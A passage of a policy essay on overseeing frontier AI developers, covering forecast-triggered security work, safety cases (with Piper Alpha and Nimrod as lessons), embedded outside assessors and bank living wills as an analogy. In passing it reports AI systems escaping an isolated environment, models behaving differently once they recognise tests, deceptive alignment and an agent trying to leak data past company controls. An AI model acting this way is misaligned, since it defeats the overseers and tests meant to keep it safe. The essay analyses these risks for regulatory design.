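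A manager who looks only at the 60 percent date, fifteen months away, will conclude that a twelve-month job can wait until the end of March. Then, in late March, a new model gets into four networks. The developer had promised to revise its forecast if this happened, and on 1 April it puts the chance of reaching five networks by 1 January 2028, nine months away, at 50 percent. Work that starts on 1 April will take a year, so on the central forecast the company will have a model worth stealing that it cannot protect for the first three months.

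The manager already had enough information in January, although better forecasting would have helped. The first forecast gave a one-in-five chance that the model would arrive within six months, which was too soon to finish the work even with an immediate start. The manager ignored that chance by planning around the most prominent date.

The best time to start depends on what it costs to be early or late. Suppose that every month the new protection stands ready before the model arrives costs $2 million, and that every month the model arrives before the protection costs $18 million, because the developer has to lock the model away and lose the income. Let p be the chance that the model has arrived by the planned finishing date. Finishing a month later saves $2 million if the model has not arrived and costs $18 million if it has. The two balance when:

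2 × (1 − p) = 18 × p, so p = 2/20, or 10 percent.

The developer should therefore aim to finish the work by the date when the chance of having reached the tier is 10 percent. Since the work takes a year, it should start as soon as the chance of reaching the tier within the next year is 10 percent. In the January forecast, that chance was already well above 10 percent, so the work should have started no later than the day of the filing.

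If work on the protection had started in January, it would have finished on 1 January 2028, closing the three-month gap on the central forecast. The model would still have about an even chance of arriving before the protection. In case it does, the plan also needs a commitment to keep the model on machines with no outside connection, and not use it, until the protection is ready.

This calculation includes only the company's own costs. If the developer would keep using an unprotected model, being late might cost it only $2 million a month, and under the same formula it would wait until the chance reached 50 percent. But the harm from a stolen model would fall mostly on others, such as hospitals and banks that the thieves used it to attack. A regulator should therefore either set the trigger itself or require the company to justify the one it chose.

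With all of this included, the relevant part of the filing could be quite short:

> "If the chance of a model getting into five networks within twelve months reaches 10 percent, the head of security will start the theft-protection programme within a week. The 2027 budget includes $21 million for this, which the head of security can spend without further approval. If a model gets into five networks before the programme is complete, we will keep that model offline and unused until then. The board approved this plan on 14 December 2026 after seeing the test results, the costs and the twelve-month schedule."

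An official can check most of this within weeks by asking for the budget, the minutes and the first purchase orders, without waiting until 2028 to see whether the forecast was accurate.

A 10 percent trigger will often start expensive work too early. The calculation allows for that, but the developer can reduce the waste by dividing the work into stages. If the first three months are spent on design and contracts and cost $1 million, the developer can check the forecast again before committing the other $20 million. If the next tier turns out to be years away, the developer has lost $1 million, and some of the design work may help to protect Heron in the meantime. Staging doesn't help with anything that takes suppliers nine months to deliver, because the developer has to order it near the start.

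A developer that wanted to delay could also claim that security work takes only three months. That claim is easier to check than a forecast about AI, because an official can compare it with how long the company's last upgrade took or ask suppliers for their delivery times. If the EU's Code of Practice required companies to state how long each tier's safeguards would take, the AI Office could compare that with the timeline estimate and see whether the company has already waited too long to start.

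## Asking for a safety case instead of a forecast

Even if Heron's developer forecast its next risk tier accurately and started building its theft protection on time, the AI Office would not know whether that protection, or the filters on the model, would be good enough. A forecast that a disaster is unlikely wouldn't settle the question, since nobody could check it in time. A safety case lets the supervisor examine the developer's reasons before the model's release.

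In a safety case, the argument connects the evidence, such as test results, to the claim, such as that a model is safe to release in a stated context. Test results alone are not a safety case, because readers have to guess how the company gets from them to its conclusion.

### A small case about biological weapons

Suppose the developer wants to claim that Heron does not materially help novices make a biological weapon. The table sets out a simplified safety case and the questions a critic might ask.

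| Part | What the developer writes | What a critic could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Heron does not materially help novices make a biological weapon." | What counts as material help? |
| Context | "This applies to the February 2027 version, used through our own service by people with no laboratory training. Help is material if it raises their chance of success by more than one percentage point over what the internet and textbooks allow." | What if the company updates the model? |
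| Step 1 | "Outside biologists chose harmless practice tasks that test the hardest skills a novice would need." | Did they leave out something important? |
| Step 2 | "In a randomised trial, novices with Heron did no better on these tasks than novices with only the internet." | Was the trial big enough to detect a difference? |
| **Step 3 (most likely to fail)** | "The trial gave novices as much help as a determined attacker could get from Heron." | What could they do with more time or other tools? |
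| Step 4 | "Our change log shows that nothing since the trial undermines the result." | Would the company notice if something did? |

The argument works only if all four steps are right. If each had a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be 66 percent. If any step is wrong, the developer is left without support for its claim, although that doesn't prove that Heron is dangerous.

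Step 2 needs a large trial. Suppose 50 novices try the tasks with Heron and 50 with only the internet, and nobody in either group finishes. If Heron gave novices a 6 percent chance of finishing, all 50 would still fail about one time in twenty. So the trial can't rule out help several times greater than the developer's limit of one percentage point. Ruling out a 1 percent chance of finishing with the same confidence would take about 300 novices using Heron. The developer could instead measure how far people get through each task, which takes fewer participants, but it would have to argue that partial progress is a good predictor of finishing.

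A bigger trial wouldn't fix step 3. Volunteers may have a few weeks, while an attacker may have a year, and may learn from strangers online how to get more out of Heron or combine it with other software. The trial data wouldn't show that the developer had underestimated these advantages. The developer can't recruit real attackers, but it can strengthen the step by switching off the filters, giving the volunteers longer and having experts coach them in using Heron.

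If step 3 fails, the developer can argue instead that Heron might be able to help a novice, but its filters and monitoring would prevent this. That argument needs different evidence, such as results from the 400 hours hired testers spent trying to get around the filters. It also depends more on context, since filters would not stop someone who has stolen the model.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

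On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Department of Energy inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", as *Oil & Gas Journal* (1990) reported. The department was short of staff and gave its inspectors too little guidance, but Cullen also doubted the inspection method itself.

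The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Parliament's safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over offshore safety from the Department of Energy. An operator could not run an installation unless HSE had accepted its case. Baily (1996), an HSE official, wrote in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995.

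Many people in the industry believe this made the North Sea safer, but researchers have published little evidence either way. Energy Voice reported on a study, led by Aberdeen University academics, of oil and gas leaks between 1995 and 2011. After allowing for the age and type of installation, the researchers found that leaks fell by an average of 3.2 percent a year, which they credited to the safety-case regime. At that rate, leaks would fall by about 40 percent over the period. Leaks are a useful measure because they can start fires like the one on Piper Alpha and are common enough to show a trend.

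The study is weaker evidence about cause. Its data begin in 1995, when operators were finishing their first round of safety cases, so it has no earlier period for comparison. It also has no comparison group of similar British platforms outside the regime, because the regulations applied throughout British waters. Operators had other reasons to prevent leaks after Piper Alpha, including a new regulator and the memory of 167 deaths.

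Counting disasters instead of leaks wouldn't help, because disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare that even twenty years without one would be weak evidence of safety.

### What the Nimrod safety case missed

The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009 by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave after he investigated for the government, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

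Regulations introduced in September 2002 had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, to catch dangers like this one. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

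BAE had listed the fire hazard from the hot pipe as H73 but never properly assessed it. It left 40 percent of all hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

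The operators at the Nimrod's base knew the aircraft best. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of them had helped to draw up its safety case and that very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That is easier to say with hindsight, but it is fairly convincing, because BAE had already listed the hazard and somebody only had to finish assessing it.

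The review traced much of the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes that will tend to see an open hazard as an unfinished form to be closed. Most of those 30 years were weak evidence of how safe the Nimrod was in its current use, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the air force began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. There had also been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod while work on the safety case was still under way.

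An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. After releasing six models without a serious incident, it might treat the safety case for the seventh as a formality, even though that model may be the first capable of serious harm.

### The review's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable". But he wanted the military to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risks instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. The official definition required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". He proposed a definition that required "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Under British safety law, this means reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

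He also recommended a single concise safety case for each type of aircraft, kept current throughout its life. He wanted the regulator and the armed forces, rather than industry, to write it, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

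Haddon-Cave said that consultants had padded military safety cases, often to justify their invoices or to give the report a "thud factor". Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

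Writing the safety case in-house lets AI developers draw on their own engineers, who know most about where a model misbehaves. But the Nimrod's crews had a stronger reason to be frank, because they would be on board if the case was wrong. A developer's engineers would bear little of the harm from a biological attack, and many own shares that could gain value from a successful release. The case therefore also needs a challenge from somebody with nothing to gain from the release.

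### Leveson's objection

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a working paper by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critique of safety cases. Leveson thinks that even good authors are prone to confirmation bias when they write one, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and a safety case starts with the belief it is supposed to test. The engineer Andrew Rae, summarising her view in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), wrote that the regulator may then adopt the author's way of thinking when it should act as an adversary.

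The Heron trial shows how this could happen without dishonesty. A team told to show that Heron doesn't help novices might run its trial, see no successes among 50 people and stop. A team told to show the opposite would give the volunteers another month and better tools. The supervisor would see only the first team's results.

According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, Leveson also argues that these can do harm apart from their cost. They can take up time, for example. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe, and gives the Nimrod as an example.

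Some practitioners doubt that the bias is serious. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft in the United States don't "suffer from it in spades". A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen no difference between how assessors worked under safety-case rules and in civil aviation. Both are experienced, but neither offers a systematic comparison, and assessors who share a bias would be unlikely to notice it in each other.

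Habli and colleagues make a better defence. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but point out that critics could ask the same questions about any other safety activity. They also reject the charge that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. In a review of Leveson's paper published by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), Wilkinson adds that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology, and that complying was neither cheap nor easy for the companies. The failed inspections on Piper Alpha support his view that the older approach had serious problems too, but they don't show that safety cases are free of bias.

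Leveson's critique is best treated as a list of problems a mandate has to guard against. Independent challenge is the obvious protection, but appointing an adviser does not guarantee it. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off on the safety case without reading it. A regulator should therefore require evidence of the challenge, such as the objections the challenger raised, the tests it ran and the changes the developer made in response.

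A mandate can also require someone other than the author to write the strongest case that Heron does help novices, and require the developer to answer it point by point. The people who run the system should contribute too, because a filter may look reliable in a report while the staff who monitor it know that alerts often wait until Monday morning.

### Safety cases for AI

Much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI so far consists of sketches, which set out what a developer would have to show without showing it for a real model. The UK AI Security Institute has been one of the main sources. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues from the institute and elsewhere, considers an AI agent that might try to leak data from the company using it. Testers try to make the agent get data past the company's controls. Their failure counts as evidence only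 if they drew out the agent's full abilities and the controls work as well in real use as in the tests. The developer must also extrapolate cautiously from the tests to the chance of a leak. These conditions resemble step 3 of the Heron case and are hard to meet for the same reason.

Academic critics want safety cases to have stronger foundations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, uses methods from older safety-critical industries to rethink how researchers build these cases. It applies the methods to dangerous weapons knowledge and to deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. It, too, starts from theoretical sketches.

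OpenAI has gone further towards using safety cases in its own decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

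The guidelines include several protections against the failures in the Nimrod case, as Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- A different team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
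- If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report directly answers Leveson if its author feels free to be blunt. By 9 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whoever is right, an employee asked to argue against a major training run will probably think about the dismissals.

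Outsiders also can't confirm that the model described in a published safety case is the one customers are using. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points this out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) and contrasts AI with operating systems, where outsiders can check each component against a digital fingerprint. For Heron, a fingerprint would let an auditor confirm the model version named in the context, but it wouldn't show whether the argument was sound.

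### What the evidence can support

Developers can make their strongest safety cases for models that plainly lack a dangerous ability. If novices make no progress on a dangerous task after months of help from a model with its filters off, readers have good reason to believe the model is of little use to such people. But this argument stops holding as models improve. Developers then usually argue that their safeguards prevent misuse, and testers can support that claim by reporting how long they took to get around the filters. That evidence covers only the methods they tried, so the company has to repeat the tests as attackers learn new ones.

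It is much harder to support a claim that a capable model would not misuse its abilities if it had the chance. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

A change of this kind has already affected a release. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It added filters aimed at these weapons and strengthened its protection against theft. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards. The example shows that losing an argument for safety can change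 how a willing company releases a model. Because Anthropic was following its own policy and judging its own evidence, it doesn't show whether a mandate would have the same effect on a reluctant company.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was a bigger change, but a written safety case does not appear to have caused it. The company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The guidelines on safety cases came about six weeks later.

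Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It then resumed some of this training but held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later releases. A safety-case rule is supposed to make training runs wait for evidence in this way. But according to Liu, some online commenters objected that outsiders had only the company's word that the safeguards were ready, and others suspected that a company could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing run.

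### When nobody can make a convincing case

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against making AI progress depend on safety cases at present. Westover contends that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects the result to be "safetywashing", in which developers carry on as before but with a stamp of approval.

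If no compelling case exists, a strict auditor would instead reject every case it received, which would stop development of such models. Westover also lists the risk of pausing for too long, though as a lesser worry. Which outcome occurs depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Britain's offshore regulations barred operators from running a platform without an accepted case. Under the EU's Code, the developer decides whether its risks are acceptable, which makes Westover's outcome more likely.

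Westover also objects that, even with perfect auditors, a safety case for release would come too late to prevent the theft of a dangerous model during development. And a company that waits until the last moment to slow down may not be able to stop in time. Westover would rather limit AI research directly, for example by restricting the computing power companies use for it.

A forecast can reduce the timing problem. The 10 percent trigger that starts work on Heron's theft protection could also require the developer to submit a draft safety case for the stronger model, covering training and storage as well as release. The draft would contain few test results, but it would list the tests the developer plans to run and the results that would make it stop. A supervisor could object to a weak test in time to design a better one, and the developer would find it harder to lower the standard after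 seeing the results.

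## Choosing who reads and checks the documents

Large American banks have been filing plans for their own failure since 2012, and how much anyone used them depended heavily on who read them and when. These resolution plans, or "living wills", explain how a bank could fail without a government bailout or a wider panic. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) counts 914 plans from 163 institutions by the end of 2023. In the early years, preparing them cost each company between $500,000 and $105 million a year.

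### Two kinds of living will

Most large American banks belong to a holding company, which may also own brokers and other financial businesses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the biggest holding companies to explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy. They file these plans with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. A separate FDIC rule from 2011 requires a plan for the bank itself. The FDIC takes over a failed bank instead of a bankruptcy court, so the main reader of this plan is the agency that would have to carry it out.

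The two agencies can reject a Dodd-Frank plan if they agree that it isn't credible. The company then usually has 90 days to fix the "deficiencies", meaning weaknesses that could make the plan unworkable. If it doesn't, the agencies can make it hold more capital or cash, or limit its growth. If it still hasn't fixed the deficiencies two years later, they can make it sell parts of its business.

In April 2016, US regulators rejected the living wills of five of the eight largest US banks. According to *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), they told the banks to project how much capital and cash they would need while failing, and the banks built those projections into their internal rules for deciding when to file for bankruptcy. Gould, a critic of living wills who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, understands that the projections have limited what some banks can do in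 normal times. The banks also reorganised their subsidiaries. In the FDIC's 2023 podcast *Living Wills*, Ryan Tetrick, of the FDIC branch that prepares for large failures, said the banks had eliminated hundreds of legal entities.

A critic and a defender of the planning duty both say it changed decisions, which is good evidence that it did. The power to reject plans probably mattered a great deal, since the banks treated the agencies' supposedly optional guidance as binding once a second rejection could lead to a forced sale. It is harder to say whether the changes were worth making, because none of the eight banks has failed since and the simpler structures have not been tested.

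Gould also complains that the agencies rejected the five plans for failing to meet expectations they had never published. If he is right, the banks had to guess what the agencies wanted in that round of filings. An AI regulator could avoid this by publishing its standard well before the first filing date.

### Why reviewers found fewer weaknesses

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the two agencies' feedback on Dodd-Frank plans. The figures in its *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) add up to 104 weaknesses in the plans from 2013 and 2014, 46 in 2015, 10 in 2017 and 2018, 6 in 2019 and 2020, and 4 each in 2021 and 2023. The agencies found none in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones, according to FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters for Certain Domestic and Foreign Banking* (2026).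 The rounds aren't quite comparable, because different banks filed in different years. In the first round, the agencies didn't label individual weaknesses, so GAO had to decide what counted as one.

Officials told GAO that the plans had "matured". They said their reviews began with basic issues and later also covered whether banks could carry out their strategies, which suggests that the reviews became more demanding. Banks also fixed nearly every weakness by the deadline. Some weaknesses disappeared for reasons that had little to do with the plans. The agencies have found no weaknesses related to capital since 2015, which Federal Reserve officials partly credited to a separate rule that makes the largest banks hold more debt that can absorb losses.

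Alternatively, the marking may have become easier. Once the agencies had published detailed guidance, a bank could write a plan to match it. Both agencies must also agree before a weakness counts as a deficiency, and GAO found seven cases in which they disagreed. Under the current rule, the milder label applies when they disagree. In *A Lighter Supervisory Touch but Not a Lower Bar*, the law firm Moore & Van Allen reads the May 2026 feedback as a possible shift in supervision, because the agencies left it to the banks to work out how to improve. FDIC board member Gould abstained from the vote to release that feedback because he sees problems with the whole process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

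The timing supports the first explanation for most of the fall. Of the 174 weaknesses in GAO's count, 150 were in plans from 2013 to 2015, so more lenient reviewing in 2026 can explain only the last step, from four to zero. But GAO did not assess the plans itself. The agencies could settle the matter by giving today's reviewers a few plans from 2015, with the dates and bank names removed. If the reviewers found far fewer weaknesses than their predecessors had, the standard must have dropped. The EU's AI Office could run the same check on old safety frameworks every few years at little cost.

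### Three failures in 2023

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and state regulators closed the bank on Friday. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic on 1 May. None of the three had filed a Dodd-Frank plan. SVB and First Republic had filed the FDIC's other kind of plan in December 2022, but Signature's first was not due until June 2023.

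According to the FDIC inspector general's report *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the FDIC had not finished reviewing either plan and had sent no feedback. An initial review takes about four months, so these reviews would have run until the start of April. The unit responsible had 21 plans to read at once. It had asked for 16 more permanent staff for 2023 and got approval for 11.

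The FDIC had also lost several years by suspending the filing requirement in November 2018 while it considered changing the rule. It did not lift the suspension for the largest banks until January 2021. The inspector general estimates that without the pause, SVB would have filed its first plan in 2019 and Signature in 2021. SVB instead filed its first plan in 2022, which had the weaknesses of a first attempt. It listed no potential buyers for the bank and did not set out how much cash the bank would need.

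A separate FDIC division handles much of the work when a bank fails, but its staff got access to SVB's plan only on 9 March, the day before the bank closed. They told the inspector general that because they hadn't had access earlier, they knew too little about the bank's staff, technology and business.

Tetrick was more favourable, calling the two plans "very, very useful" even though his colleagues were still reviewing them. He said the plans helped the FDIC to work out which parts of each bank were valuable, answer bidders' questions and deal with foreign regulators about SVB's overseas business. He had reason to defend his own branch's work, but his examples are specific, and they conflict with the inspector general's account less than they seem to. The FDIC got some use out of the facts in the plans, but it would have got more if the plans had been complete and the right staff had read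 them sooner.

The strategies in the plans were less useful. SVB's plan described selling the bank whole or in parts. Instead, officials invoked an emergency exception over the weekend to protect all depositors, including those above the insurance limit, and the failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. Gould guesses that neither the FDIC nor SVB had planned for anything like that.

### Whether to keep, strengthen or scrap the plans

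Zhang thinks living wills fail because regulators are afraid to use them. In a panic, officials can't tell whether one bank is in trouble or all of them. Rich and well-connected depositors demand a rescue, and a mistake could cause a recession, so officials choose the kind of bailout that has worked before over a plan nobody has tried. Zhang's American example is weaker than it looks, because SVB had the FDIC's kind of plan, not the Dodd-Frank kind that the article mainly criticises. The Swiss example is stronger. The Swiss regulator approved Credit Suisse's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement" a year before the bank collapsed in March 2023. When the bank failed, the authorities set the plans aside and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with government support.

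Zhang would extend the regime to more mid-sized institutions, perhaps all with more than $25 billion in assets, so that regulators could practise on failures that wouldn't threaten the economy. He doubts that writing the plans improves how banks run themselves, because updating a tenth plan takes little thought. He may be right about the tenth plan, but the reorganisations after 2016 suggest that earlier plans had a substantial effect.

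Gould would scrap the FDIC's plans and have companies file Dodd-Frank plans only every five to ten years. He has written living wills for banks and describes them as the product of a compliance exercise, too long to use in an emergency. He also objects that the FDIC is asking banks to do its job. He is less persuasive when he suggests that planning may have made the FDIC worse at handling failures. He cites an estimate of $45 billion in extra costs over fifteen years, but costs began rising with the financial crisis, several years before banks filed their first plans.

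The advocacy group Better Markets takes the opposite view in *The Banking Agencies Must Strengthen Resolution Planning to End the Contagion, Chaos* (2023), arguing that the three banks would not have failed if they had had current, workable plans. That goes too far, since a plan for closing a bank doesn't stop its depositors from leaving. The paper's narrower point, that all large banks need plans with a failure scenario and a way to keep depositors' money available, fits the inspector general's findings better.

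The FDIC is moving towards Gould's position. Its 2024 rule requires full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. In 2025 it waived the failure scenario requirement. In June 2026 it proposed to exempt the smaller banks, drop more than half of the required content and stop judging whether plans are credible, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Comments closed in August. FDIC chairman Travis Hill said the existing approach had produced "lengthy narrative plans" instead of the key information the agency needs, according to S&P Global. Dodd-Frank plans remain compulsory, every two years for the eight largest US banks and every three for the others. Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters and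 Resolution-Related* that he expected to discuss changes to those plans, too, with the Federal Reserve.

Parts of the proposal make sense given what happened in 2023. Banks would still report the facts the FDIC would need on the day a bank fails, along with new ones, such as a map of their computer systems and the hour at which they stop processing payments. A companion proposal would adjust insurance charges for banks that can quickly fill an online data room for bidders. The FDIC would write the strategy itself, much as European authorities already do for their banks. But it would give up its power to find one of these plans not credible. It would keep its separate power to reject Dodd-Frank plans, and how banks responded to the 2016 rejections suggests that such a power can change a company's decisions.

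An AI regulator can use both approaches. The AI Office could collect each developer's test results, computing budget and training schedule, and estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier. It should still require the developer's own estimate. If Heron's developer predicts 15 months and the office's staff predict 8, the office has good reason to ask questions. The office would also learn from the developer's estimate what its managers were planning for.

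### Four possible readers

Supervisors aren't the only possible readers. The table compares four who might read a frontier developer's filings.

| Reader | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, such as the AI Office | Full documents, and can demand more | Some technical staff, but few | No stake in sales, though open to political pressure | Can fine the company, order changes or recall a model |
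| Independent assessor, such as a testing organisation | Whatever the company or the law allows, sometimes close to an employee's | Usually the highest of the four | Often relies on the company for access | Can publish criticism but can't stop a release |
| Investors | Published documents and what managers tell them | Good on finance, usually weaker on AI safety | Profit if the product sells | Can withhold money or replace directors |
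| The public, including journalists and academics | Published documents only | Ranges from none to expert | Mostly high | Can complain, stop buying or press for new laws |

No reader in the table is strong in every column. An assessor can't order the company to fix a serious flaw it finds, so a mandate should require it to send its full findings to the supervisor, who can order the fix but may otherwise miss the flaw.

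Investors are the least promising of the four. The British emissions rule probably worked partly because investors mostly wanted reported emissions to fall. But an investor who reads that Heron's successor may soon break into five networks out of ten could reasonably conclude that it will also be better at writing software, and buy more shares.

### What METR found in the withheld material

A review from October 2026 shows how much an assessor's access can matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion as its best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited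 and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as its agreement, and a supervisor who recorded only the agreement would miss it. Good safeguards may keep the risk low when a stronger model arrives, but if the risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, the next model could change that.

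METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing what a monitoring system misses could help somebody evade it. But anyone who read only the public report would have got too favourable a view of the monitoring. The review shows that redactions can make a company look better than it should, and that readers can't tell whether this has happened without help from someone who has seen both versions. It is only one review of one company, so it doesn't show that redactions usually have this effect.

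### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

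OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The value of such an agreement depends a good deal on its scope, because an assessor permitted to study how a model behaves in tests might never see whether the company has hired the security team.

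Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners are public officials with a legal right to be there, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR is there under an agreement with the company. An assessor that values its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. METR's October review was blunt, which is reassuring, but a review that could delay an important release will be a harder test of an assessor's candor.

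METR now works with both companies, so it can compare their practices, which neither company's own staff can do. But if METR has a blind spot, it may miss the same problem at both. OpenAI's use of four assessors somewhat reduces this risk.

A mandate could keep the benefits and fix some of the weaknesses. The supervisor could approve the choice of assessor and the scope of its work. The mandate could require a company to give three months' notice and explain why before ending an assessor's access. The assessor could send its unredacted report to the supervisor and the company on the same day, so that redactions would affect only what the public sees. The yearly audit that New York's lawmakers dropped might have supported rules like these.

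### What regulators can handle

The AI Office is limited more by a shortage of people who can use its formal powers well than by the powers themselves. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, while the Federal Reserve alone had 144 people assessing living wills in 2015. This comparison somewhat overstates the Federal Reserve's advantage, because it had many more companies to review, but it received their plans on a fixed timetable, which AI models don't follow.

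Timing could be the AI Office's biggest difficulty. A developer doesn't have to send its risk report until the day its model goes on the market. If the office took four months over a first review, as the FDIC does, customers would have used the model for four months before the developer received any feedback, and the next model might be nearly finished. The office can't read everything closely in time, so it should decide in advance what to read first. For Heron's successor, that might be the timeline estimate, the tests nearest to the next tier and the conditions that would undermine the safety argument. The office should also ask for drafts of those parts before release. The 2019 rule on Dodd-Frank plans set deadlines for the regulators' feedback as well as for the banks' filings, and an AI mandate could do the same.

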